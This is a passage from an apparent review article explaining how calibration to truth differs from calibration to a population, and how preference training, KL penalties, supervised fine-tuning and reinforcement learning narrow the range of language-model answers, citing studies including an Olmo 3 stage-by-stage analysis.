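and the two sides are equal only if p(a) = h(a) for every answer. The expected log loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the population's shares exactly.

On the income-inequality survey, the proportional model has an expected log loss of 1.17. The even model, which assigns 25 percent to each policy, has a loss of 1.39. The concentrated model has a loss of 2.57, because 45 percent of respondents chose policies to which it assigns only a third of a percent each.

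A reward for matching the respondent's answer has a different optimum. A model that always answers A matches a random respondent 55 percent of the time, while the proportional model matches only 37.5 percent. Training with this reward therefore favours concentrating on the most common answer, even when the data contain the whole range of answers.

Log loss can also measure calibration to the truth if the outcomes are correct answers instead of survey responses. Minimizing it moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of whatever outcomes the researcher supplies, so readers can't tell which kind of calibration a study measures just from its use of log loss.

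### Matching a population

A model is calibrated to a population G if, for every question x and every answer a,

p(a | x) = h(a | x, G).

Sorensen and colleagues call calibration to a population "distributional pluralism." It requires a model's distribution of answers to match the population's on each question separately, whereas calibration to the truth holds on average over many questions. The total variation distance between the two distributions measures how far the model is from matching the population.

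In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) show that common explanations of calibration fit both calibration to the truth and calibration to a population. For example, events that a calibrated model gives a 70 percent probability should happen 70 percent of the time. The event could be that the model's answer is right, or that a person chooses that answer. Slocum and colleagues use "calibration" in both senses within one paper. In their theory, a model is well calibrated if its outputs match the preferences of the population it learned from, but their experiments measure calibration on factual multiple-choice tests.

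Calibration to a population is also undefined until someone specifies the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer. Even with a specified population, the average can misrepresent every group in it. If half of a country splits 90 to 10 on a policy and the other half splits 10 to 90, a model that matches the national average of 50 to 50 has a TV distance of 0.40 from each half.

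### The two notions on four kinds of question

No answer distribution can be calibrated to both the truth and the population on a settled fact that part of the public disputes. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses the shape of the Earth, using figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults in which 80 percent say it is round, 10 percent say it is flat and 10 percent are unsure. A model that matched these shares would tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and it would also be poorly calibrated to the truth. Across a hundred settled questions with the same shares, its most likely answer would always be right but would have only 80 percent confidence, giving an ECE of 0.20. A model that gave the right answer 99 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0.01 and a TV distance of 0.19 from the public.

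In forecasting, the two kinds of calibration can differ even when all the experts agree. Suppose every economist on a panel puts the chance of a recession next year at 30 percent. If a survey allows only "yes" or "no" and each economist gives the likelier answer, they will all answer "no" despite their uncertainty. A model calibrated to the panel's answers would always answer "no", whereas one calibrated to the truth would give "yes" a probability of 30 percent if the economists' estimate is sound.

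A divided panel can be stronger evidence for an answer than the share of members who choose it suggests. If 101 economists each have a 55 percent chance of correctly judging whether a higher minimum wage has reduced employment in some region, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 economists, the majority is almost certain to be right, even though only about 55 percent of them are in it. Wagner and Abend use this effect to argue that the share of people who choose an answer can understate the probability that it is correct, though they add that the effect holds only in some domains. Economists read the same studies, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

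Calibration to the truth has no clear meaning for a pure question of values, because the ECE formula uses the accuracy in each bin, which researchers cannot calculate for such questions. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers, but they have not agreed on an answer key that researchers could use.

| Kind of question | Calibration to the truth | Calibration to a population |
|---|---|---|
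| Dispute about values | No answer key | Measurable with a survey |
| Open empirical dispute | Meaningful, but nobody can check it yet | Measurable; experts and the public may differ |
| Forecast | Measurable after the date | Measurable beforehand; shares are not probabilities |
| Settled fact the public disputes | Measurable now | Measurable, but includes the public's errors |

### When the majority's answer counts as correct

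Some researchers calculate an ECE on disputed questions anyway by counting the majority's answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose every question in a test has a 55 percent majority, and a model always gives the majority's answer 55 percent. Its accuracy is 100 percent and its confidence is 55 percent, so its ECE is 0.45 and it looks severely underconfident, even though it describes the population perfectly. The concentrated model, which gives the majority's answer 99 percent, would have an ECE of 0.01. Minimizing this measure would therefore train a model to concentrate its probability on the majority's answer.

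Baan and colleagues tested the point on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators were closely divided. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" that reported the exact human shares had perfect accuracy and an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, was right on 74 percent of the pairs but had a better ECE of 0.14.

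Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single temperature, lowered RoBERTa's ECE, the usual measure of calibration, from 0.14 to 0.03. But the model still described human disagreement poorly, and its average TV distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the worst mismatches, but it also reduced the number of pairs on which the model matched people almost exactly.

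The problem comes more from using the majority answer as the label than from the ECE formula. If a researcher draws one respondent at random for each question and counts that person's answer as correct, the model that reports 55 percent is right 55 percent of the time, and its expected ECE is zero. The concentrated model's expected ECE is 0.44. However, ECE can still hide errors on individual questions because it averages across them. If the leading answer has 70 percent support on half the questions and 40 percent on the other half, a model that always reports 55 percent has an expected ECE of zero under random labels but is 15 points off on every question. Baan and colleagues therefore use TV distance to compare the model's answer distribution with people's on each question.

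Wagner and Abend reply that this treats the proportion of people who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct. Their criticism is right for the shape of the Earth, where the answer does not depend on what anyone thinks. It applies less to sentence pairs that readers can reasonably interpret in different ways, and not at all to values, where the range of views is the only thing to measure. Baan and colleagues' objection does not apply to ECE measurements on factual questions with a reliable answer key, which provide most of the evidence on overconfidence in aligned models.

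In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues accept that both kinds of calibration matter but argue that one distribution cannot express both. If a model assigns 25 percent to each of four answers, a reader cannot tell whether people are evenly divided or the model does not know.

### From a narrower spread to lost uncertainty

The worry that alignment destroys information about uncertainty rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

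1. Training on text prediction makes a model's probabilities follow the frequencies of answers in text.
2. Those frequencies reflect how much people disagree.
3. Alignment narrows the probabilities.
4. The aligned model has therefore lost information about uncertainty.

The mathematics of log loss supports the claim about text prediction, since a base model minimises its loss by reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to the meaning of answers. Suppose a base model has 70 percent confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. It could lower its loss by making its favoured answers a little less likely whenever its confidence is 70 percent. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that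 a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Theory only partly supports the assumption that real training makes the easy ones.

The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. The step-by-step result fits the theory, because a model that hasn't yet worked through a problem cannot easily predict what it will answer. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated either.

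All these questions had known answers, however, so the experiments show calibration to the truth on factual questions, but they do not show that a base model's probabilities match the spread of opinion. Those probabilities should also depend on the form of the prompt. Wagner and Abend compare the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next. After the phrase alone, the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it there. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because "are" is then the right answer. So even an ideal base model could give one policy nearly all the probability when the inequality question looks like an exam item, and spread its answers across several policies when the same words open an essay.

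Direct tests on surveys count against the premise. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, to 43 models. The US public divides almost evenly when asked their sex, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers had similar entropy on both questions. Averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform whatever the question. On average across the questions, the models' answers were no closer to the census figures than to a uniform distribution.

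These models are now old, and most of the questions concern personal circumstances, not opinions, although the researchers report the same pattern on opinion surveys. The method also relies on the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters, which can differ from the answers it writes. Still, someone who saw only the wide spread of these base models' answers might have mistaken it for human disagreement, when it mostly reflected insensitivity to the question. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census.

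The second premise, that text frequencies reflect disagreement, is only loosely true. Writers leave out what is obvious and mention what is unusual. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Some groups also publish far more than others, and one enthusiast can write a thousand posts about basic income. Pollsters weight their samples to correct for such imbalances, but raw web text has no such correction. Even a perfect record of what people believe would not give the probability that a belief is true.

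A model's spread can also arise where nobody disagrees. Every source may give the same birth date for a little-known person, but a model that has not learned it will spread its probability over many dates. More training or a search could remove this spread, because it comes from missing knowledge. A model may also vary its answers to "What is the minimum wage?" because the answer depends on the country and the question does not name one. Researchers usually call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from the question or the data aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty includes both ambiguous wording and genuine disagreement.

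A measure such as entropy combines the spread from all these causes into one number. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical question answering, reports that common measures of total uncertainty become much less reliable when the question is ambiguous. Some methods isolate the effect of wording by generating several clarified versions of a question and measuring how much the answers change between them. If the answers to "What is the minimum wage in France?" are stable, the original spread arose because the question didn't name a country. Clarification would not remove the spread in answers about whether euthanasia should be legal if that spread reflected real disagreement.

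Whether narrowing is a loss depends on why the answers originally varied. A model has improved if it stops varying because it has learned the birth date, but it has become overconfident if it has only settled on a guess. A model that always assumes the user means France has lost variety without learning anything. Narrowing discards information about people's views only where the variation reflected disagreement. The third premise, that alignment narrows a model's answers, can therefore be true in a given case even when nothing of value is lost.

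The conclusion also assumes that a model can express uncertainty only by varying its answers, which Wagner and Abend reject. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always predicts heads is right 60 percent of the time, while someone who predicts heads on a random 60 percent of flips is right only 52 percent of the time. A predictor who knows the chance is 60 percent therefore does best by always saying heads. They conclude that researchers make a category error when they treat an assistant's answer probabilities as its confidence and call it miscalibrated on that basis. In their view, a model should state its probabilities in the reply, and always giving the same answer may be optimal when a prompt calls for a prediction.

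This reply shows that narrowing alone does not prove a loss of uncertainty, but it does not show that the uncertainty survives. A model that always says "heads" may or may not represent the odds, and only a further question can reveal which. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities models state in words are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than token probabilities. A user who receives only the answer doesn't see the stated probabilities anyway.

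The coin argument also assumes that there is a correct prediction to reward. No answer to whether euthanasia should be legal is right more often than the others, so accuracy cannot justify giving one answer every time. Preference training rewards answers to such questions according to the judges' approval, so a model that concentrates on the best-scoring answer reflects the judges' preferences.

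## How preference training enlarges a majority

Judges often disagree about which of two responses is better. Preference training could in principle teach a model to reproduce that disagreement, but Slocum and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly meets the usual training objective gives the majority's answer far more often than the majority's size would justify.

### From comparisons to scores

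Suppose a developer shows many raters two replies to the question "Should the minimum wage go up?" Reply a argues for an increase and reply b argues against it. A share p of the raters prefer a.

The reward model in RLHF gives each reply a score r. The usual way to turn scores into predicted preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from the 1950s:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

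The developer adjusts the scores to minimize log loss on the raters' choices. Log loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the actual ones, so the best scores satisfy

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An 80/20 split produces a score difference of 1.39, and a 55/45 split produces one of 0.20. We can calculate p from the difference, so the scores preserve the split. If the final model is more one-sided than the raters, the cause must be how training uses the scores.

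### From scores to a one-sided model

The developer next trains the assistant to give replies that score well. If training maximized only the average score, the best model would always give the higher-scoring reply, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51/49 split, where the model would never express the view of the 49 percent.

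RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the assistant as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence between the two models and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the model that maximizes J, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into J gives

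J = β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π*(a)).

Training cannot change the first term. The sum in the second term is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore π*. With two replies, Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, with the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that power is 10, and at β = 0.01 it is 100.

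DPO has the same optimum. It treats β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as the score of reply a, and setting the difference between two such scores equal to ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the same equation.

The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's reply if the reference model gave both replies equally often.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
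| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it does not apply directly to a training run that rescales them.

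If the reference model gives each answer equal probability, the optimal model answers as if it were sampling from the raters' shares at a temperature of β. A penalty weight β of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1, applied to whole replies instead of single tokens.

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers. Each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(a) times the share of people who like that answer best, with the share again raised to the power 1/β. In the income-inequality survey, if the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the 55 percent majority's answer 99.996 percent of the time, and only about one user in 23,000 receives any of the other three. At β = 0.2, twice the top of the usual range, it still gives the majority's answer 99.2 percent of the time. The concentrated model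 in the running example is therefore mild compared with what this formula predicts.

The extension assumes that one score per answer can account for all the raters' comparisons. This assumption fails if, for example, most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

The majority in these calculations is a majority of raters, who may differ from the public and who compare whole replies rather than policies. If 80 percent of raters prefer a balanced overview of euthanasia to a reply that takes a side, then by the same formula the model will almost always give the overview.

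### Whether the penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. It can be written as

−H(π) − Σ π(a) ln π_ref(a),

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers. The first term penalizes a narrow distribution. The second penalizes answers that the reference model rarely gives. Because β multiplies both terms, a developer who lowers it to let the assistant depart further from the reference model also weakens the protection for variety. Slocum and colleagues' proposed repair, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights.

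Maximizing the score concentrates the answers, and the penalty is too weak at its usual settings to prevent this. Without the penalty, a 51/49 split would produce a model that always gives the answer that the 51 percent prefer. Calling the penalty the cause is therefore a little misleading.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the same formula to any reward, including automatic checks of mathematics and code. The objective determines how varied the best model's outputs will be. A better optimization algorithm would therefore not fix a collapsed model, because it would only bring the model closer to the collapsed optimum.

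GX-Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways the optimum can be narrow. The first is the effect in the table, where a difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β, at which even a 51/49 split leads to near certainty. The second occurs when two answers earn the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then equal for both, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If raters are evenly divided over a question but the reference model gives one answer 90 percent of the time, the optimal model does too.

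Changing the penalty may not solve the problem, although many researchers expected it to. The standard penalty, "reverse" KL divergence, is reputed to favour a single peak, while the "forward" version, which swaps the two models, is reputed to cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues find that this intuition does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because changing the penalty changes the optimum in less obvious ways. In their analysis, forward KL can also have a narrow optimum at common settings. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, disagree about the practical value of changing the penalty. They study reasoning models with automatically checked answers and describe the right choice of divergence as a powerful tool for keeping models diverse. The two positions are compatible if some alternatives to reverse KL help and others do not.

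The KL penalty also keeps every answer's probability above zero if the reference model does, but that probability can be very small. In the 80/20 case at β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, and few users would notice the difference between that and zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), on checking the steps of mathematical reasoning, relies on both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to avoid collapse.

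### When the reference model already leans one way

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when training almost eliminates a minority's preference. They show that this can happen even with a strong penalty, because the trained model inherits its reference model's leaning.

Suppose the reference model gives reply a 99 percent of the time, but 80 percent of raters prefer b. At β = 1, the odds in favour of a are 99 × 0.25, or about 25 to 1, so the optimal model still gives a 96 percent of the time. The minority's answer wins because the reference model happened to favour it. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds outweigh the reference model's, and the optimal model gives b 99.99 percent of the time. Neither setting comes near the 80/20 split. The formula reproduces the raters' shares on every question only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both replies equally often.

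A reference model that favors the minority's answer can cancel the effect of a small majority among raters. At β = 0.1, a 55/45 split multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 7.4. If the reference model gives the minority's answer 90 percent of the time, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 45 percent of the time. With an even start, it would do so 88 percent of the time. The first result is closer to the raters' split only by coincidence, but the difference between the two shows that nobody can predict a model's final answers from the raters' split alone.

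Earlier researchers often blamed one-sided models on flawed reward models, which may overfit a small set of comparisons or reduce many people's preferences to one score. Xiao and colleagues' argument holds even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

In most pairs of replies sampled from two small reference models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. After standard RLHF at β = 1, the average KL divergence between Llama's preferences and the reward model's was 2.23. A model that always chose a reply the reward model preferred only 11 percent of the time would have the same divergence.

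These measurements compare individual texts, though, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one with the same message. A model could also strongly favour one wording over another and still express both viewpoints equally often, if the viewpoint with the less likely wording could be phrased in more ways. The experiment therefore shows that reference models assign very uneven probabilities to texts, but not how uneven they are across opinions.

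### What the raters' choices leave out

The calculation so far assumes that raters' choices accurately reflect what people want. Two other explanations for models' narrow range of answers depend on those choices misrepresenting what people want.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data. In one example, a minority of students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families, but preference training gives these students' interest too little weight.

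This happens because a comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose eight out of ten students find the grant information mildly annoying and lose 1 point each from it, while the other two gain 10 points each. Including it gives an average gain of 1.2 points per student. Yet 80 percent of the students prefer the reply without it, so the reward model scores that reply higher. At β = 0.1, and with a reference model that is equally likely to give either reply, the optimal assistant would leave the information out 99.9999 percent of the time.

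Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning on pooled data ranks replies as the Borda count does, a voting method that scores each option by how many other options voters rank below it. Average benefit is a reply's benefit averaged over all hidden contexts, while the Borda count averages the share of alternatives with a lower benefit. If benefits are roughly normally distributed, this share rises with a reply's benefit along an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so a very large benefit counts for hardly more than a fairly large one.

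Hidden context can lead the reward model to favour the wrong reply, but the score difference in the example is only 1.39, which is too small to make the assistant one-sided by itself. The weak penalty turns that difference into near certainty. On a contested question, a group with a lot at stake can therefore be disadvantaged at both stages, because neither the reward model's scores reflect how much its members care nor the training objective how many of them there are.

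Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to another fault in the data, which they call typicality bias. Drawing on findings from cognitive psychology, they argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and consider it a central cause of collapse, whereas earlier work blamed the training algorithm. Skobelev and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that raters tend to choose replies to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons would measure the bias more precisely but would not remove it.

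A slight bias toward familiar replies can greatly enlarge a majority. Suppose a reply's score includes a bonus of λ ln π_ref(a) for familiarity. The formula for the optimal model then raises the reference probability to the power 1 + λ/β. If the reference model gives one reply 60 percent of the time and an equally good one 40 percent of the time, and λ is 0.1, only 51 percent of raters prefer the more familiar reply. But the optimal model gives that reply 69 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99 percent of the time at β = 0.01.

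Typicality bias and the weak penalty are therefore less at odds as explanations than Zhang and colleagues' contrast suggests, because the bias determines which answer gains an advantage and the penalty weight determines how far training enlarges that advantage. On contested questions, the favoured answer would tend to be the one that appears most often in the training text, even if raters had no opinion on the substance.

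### How close real training comes to the optimum

The formula describes a fully optimized model, but real training stops earlier. With an 80/20 split, an even reference model and β = 0.1, the optimum is to give the majority's reply 99.9999 percent of the time. A model that gives it 99 percent of the time has already achieved almost 99 percent of the possible improvement in the objective J, so further training would improve J very little. A figure of around 99 percent is much more plausible for a real model than 99.9999 percent.

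For a 55/45 split, the possible improvement is about one-fourteenth as large. Training that stops early should therefore change a model's answers least on the questions that divide raters most evenly. This partly protects contested questions, but Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early only reduces the bias, because training still moves the model towards a one-sided optimum.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models move in the predicted direction. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, using RLHF for Llama 3.1 and DPO for GPT-4.1 mini. They then asked the models questions not seen in training.

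As the formula predicts, the favoured side became more dominant with more training and with a weaker penalty, even when the original model leaned the other way. The effect extended to topics absent from the training questions and to free-text answers, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

The experiment confirms the direction of the effect better than its size. In most runs, the preferred answer in the training data was always on the same side, and with unanimous raters the formula predicts total collapse at any value of β. In some RLHF runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the questions, which is closer to the 75/25 and 55/45 splits in the theory. They report that the models became more one-sided across the training set-ups they evaluated. But a random reversal is an error in the data, not a minority's considered view. Dierking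 and colleagues also caution that their one-sided training does not resemble that of commercial models, which combines many objectives.

Real training may not move the model toward the optimum in the formula. The KL penalty is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute for free text, so developers estimate it from the replies they sample during training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of estimating the penalty don't push the model in the direction the true penalty would.

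The simplest estimate is ln(π/π_ref) for the sampled reply. If the developer subtracts it from the reward, the model's average update is correct, provided the model trains on its own fresh samples. If the developer instead adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly, its average effect is zero whatever value of β the developer reports, and the relevant optimum is the completely one-sided one. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on checkable tasks, commonly adds a different estimate to the loss, which also biases the update.

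Shah and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and tested the simplest estimate with β between 0.05 and 1. The distortion comes from how the code handles the penalty, so it could also affect training on human preferences. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore be training towards different optima.

### Disagreement and error

Enlarging a majority is sometimes correct. Suppose all raters would prefer reply a to reply b if they read carefully, but one in five clicks the wrong button. The data would split 80/20, and a model that gave b 20 percent of the time would be reproducing the raters' mistakes. Raising the odds to the tenth power removes nearly all of these errors, much as a majority vote would.

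Real datasets may contain a lot of error. Slocum and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which raters disagree 37 percent of the time. They cite research that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. Their models also performed best at a setting between standard preference training and full proportionality, and they suggest noise in the data as one possible reason.

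An 80/20 split caused by disagreement over whether euthanasia should be legal looks the same in the data as one caused by mistakes, and the reward model learns a score difference of 1.39 from either. Asking the same raters again would help separate the two, because people with a settled view should repeat their choice, while people who clicked the wrong button should mostly change it.

Even a developer who had this information could not use it in the standard objective, which applies one β to every prompt. A low value suits arithmetic and spelling, where disagreement is mostly error, but the same value also applies to contested questions such as euthanasia and the minimum wage.

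### Collapse without preference training

Some models collapse without any preference training. Dierking and colleagues also applied supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no comparisons and, in their version, no KL penalty. Their models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions before training on even a small part of the dataset.

This follows from the data they used. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss on its examples, and all of theirs gave the same side's answer, so the best model would too. When the examples vary, the best model's answers also vary. Consistent with this, Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to collapse. Depending on the model and the data, it could leave answers too similar or too varied, and further training on human examples could correct both. With preference training, the best model can be one-sided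 even when the data are divided.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model when no human has expressed a preference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the practice of maximizing the average reward. Let A(i) be the amount by which answer i's reward exceeds the model's current average. In their simplified model of training, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

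d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i) A(i) − π(j) A(j).

Training multiplies each answer's advantage by its current probability, so common answers gain faster. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 50 and 30 percent of the time and wrong answers the remaining 20 percent, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one grows in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the other in proportion to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward.

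Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable under this objective, but their account applies best when the KL penalty is absent, very weak or ineffective because of how the developer implemented it. A working penalty opposes the drift, as they acknowledge, and the optimum with such a penalty keeps equally good answers at the reference model's odds. The drift also requires worse answers for the good ones to displace, and it slows as those become rare. If all answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the odds would not change on average.

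In a test of this idea on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO ended up visiting mostly one region, despite a bonus for exploring. No raters took part, so neither hidden context nor typicality bias can explain the result. A commercial assistant may have gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and each of these can narrow its answers in a different way. Finding out which stages did so requires comparing the same model before and after each one.

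## Where in training the variety of answers is lost

Few developers publish copies of a model saved after each stage of training, so most early studies could only compare models before and after alignment as a whole.

### Early comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 study of US opinion polls is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. Some of the models trained on human feedback put almost all their probability on one answer. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden, then the US president, an approval rating of over 99 percent. But the models differed in more than their alignment, so the study could not show that human feedback caused this concentration.

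Sorensen and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2024, testing base models against their own aligned versions on opinion surveys. The aligned versions generally matched people's answers less well. Both studies concern contested questions but relied on the probabilities models gave to answer letters, which can differ sharply from what an assistant writes.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied summarization and instruction following, not opinions. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference to the variety of replies to instructions.

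Murthy, Ullman and Hu asked in 2025 whether one model can simulate a population. They had models simulate many individuals, who matched words with colours and judged how similar various concepts were. If each simulated individual's answers vary as much as those of the whole simulated population, the population is equivalent to one person asked many times. No model's answers were as diverse as real people's, and models with preference training were generally less diverse than models with only instruction tuning. Neither task involves contested questions, but the result suggests that the loss of diversity extends to associations that no rater was asked to judge.

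### Three training lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could locate the losses more exactly because the Allen Institute released a version of Olmo 3 from every stage of training. They followed three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line trains it to answer directly. Both use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages.

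The 15 tasks range from mathematics and code to summaries and stories. The most relevant is PRISM, a set of 500 prompts that the researchers use to test whether alignment imposes a single perspective on contested topics. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each training stage, measured by the average distance between the embeddings of 16 replies.

| Line and task | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
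|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, PRISM | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | 35% | 24% | 22% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety. In the Instruct line, DPO also removes a good deal. Both lines end with about the same variety, and on PRISM they keep less than a quarter of the base model's.

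The Instruct line started its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its variety, rather than from the base model. On PRISM, the full sequence runs from 100 percent for the base model down to 25 after Think fine-tuning, up to 35 after Instruct fine-tuning, then down to 24 after DPO and finally to 22. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader training data shift the sharpest drop to DPO. That is true of the Instruct line's own steps, but by far the largest loss came earlier, when the model learned to imitate reasoning during Think fine-tuning.

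They attribute that loss to the training examples. Two related models wrote all the Think examples, whereas the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, and fine-tuning on the Instruct examples restored some variety. Their explanation fits the mathematics of log loss, but the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the Instruct set leaving out written reasoning and adding examples of calling software functions. Retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might also restore some variety. The number of sources is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on its own.

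The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier stages. They kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average and between 90 and 98 percent on PRISM. The version trained only on mathematics kept 96 percent on PRISM, so rewarding correct calculations hardly affected the variety of its answers to contested prompts. However, the RL-Zero models are much weaker assistants. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

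Reinforcement learning can still reduce the variety of answers on the tasks it rewards. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 percent of the base model's variety on the same school problems, more than any other stage except fine-tuning. The developers used no KL penalty in this stage, so nothing limited the drift towards the most common correct answer.

### What the PRISM figures measure

Replies that take different positions can have similar embeddings, so a 78 percent drop in the distance between replies does not mean that 78 percent of the opinions have disappeared. The researchers therefore also used three other measures.

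On a scale from 0 to 1, variety of wording in the PRISM replies rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for Think and 0.70 for Instruct. Someone who counted only distinct words and phrases would have concluded that alignment made the answers more diverse. But the effective number of different replies, which the researchers calculated from the embeddings, fell from 4.6 for the base model to 1.6 for Instruct.

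The remaining measure comes closest to capturing opinion. A classifier checks whether two replies contradict each other or one follows from the other, and a score above 1 means that contradiction is more common. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so contradiction is still the more common relation among Think's replies but not among Instruct's. The differences are small. The classifier also compares replies sentence by sentence in order, so it can pair sentences that make unrelated points. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence.

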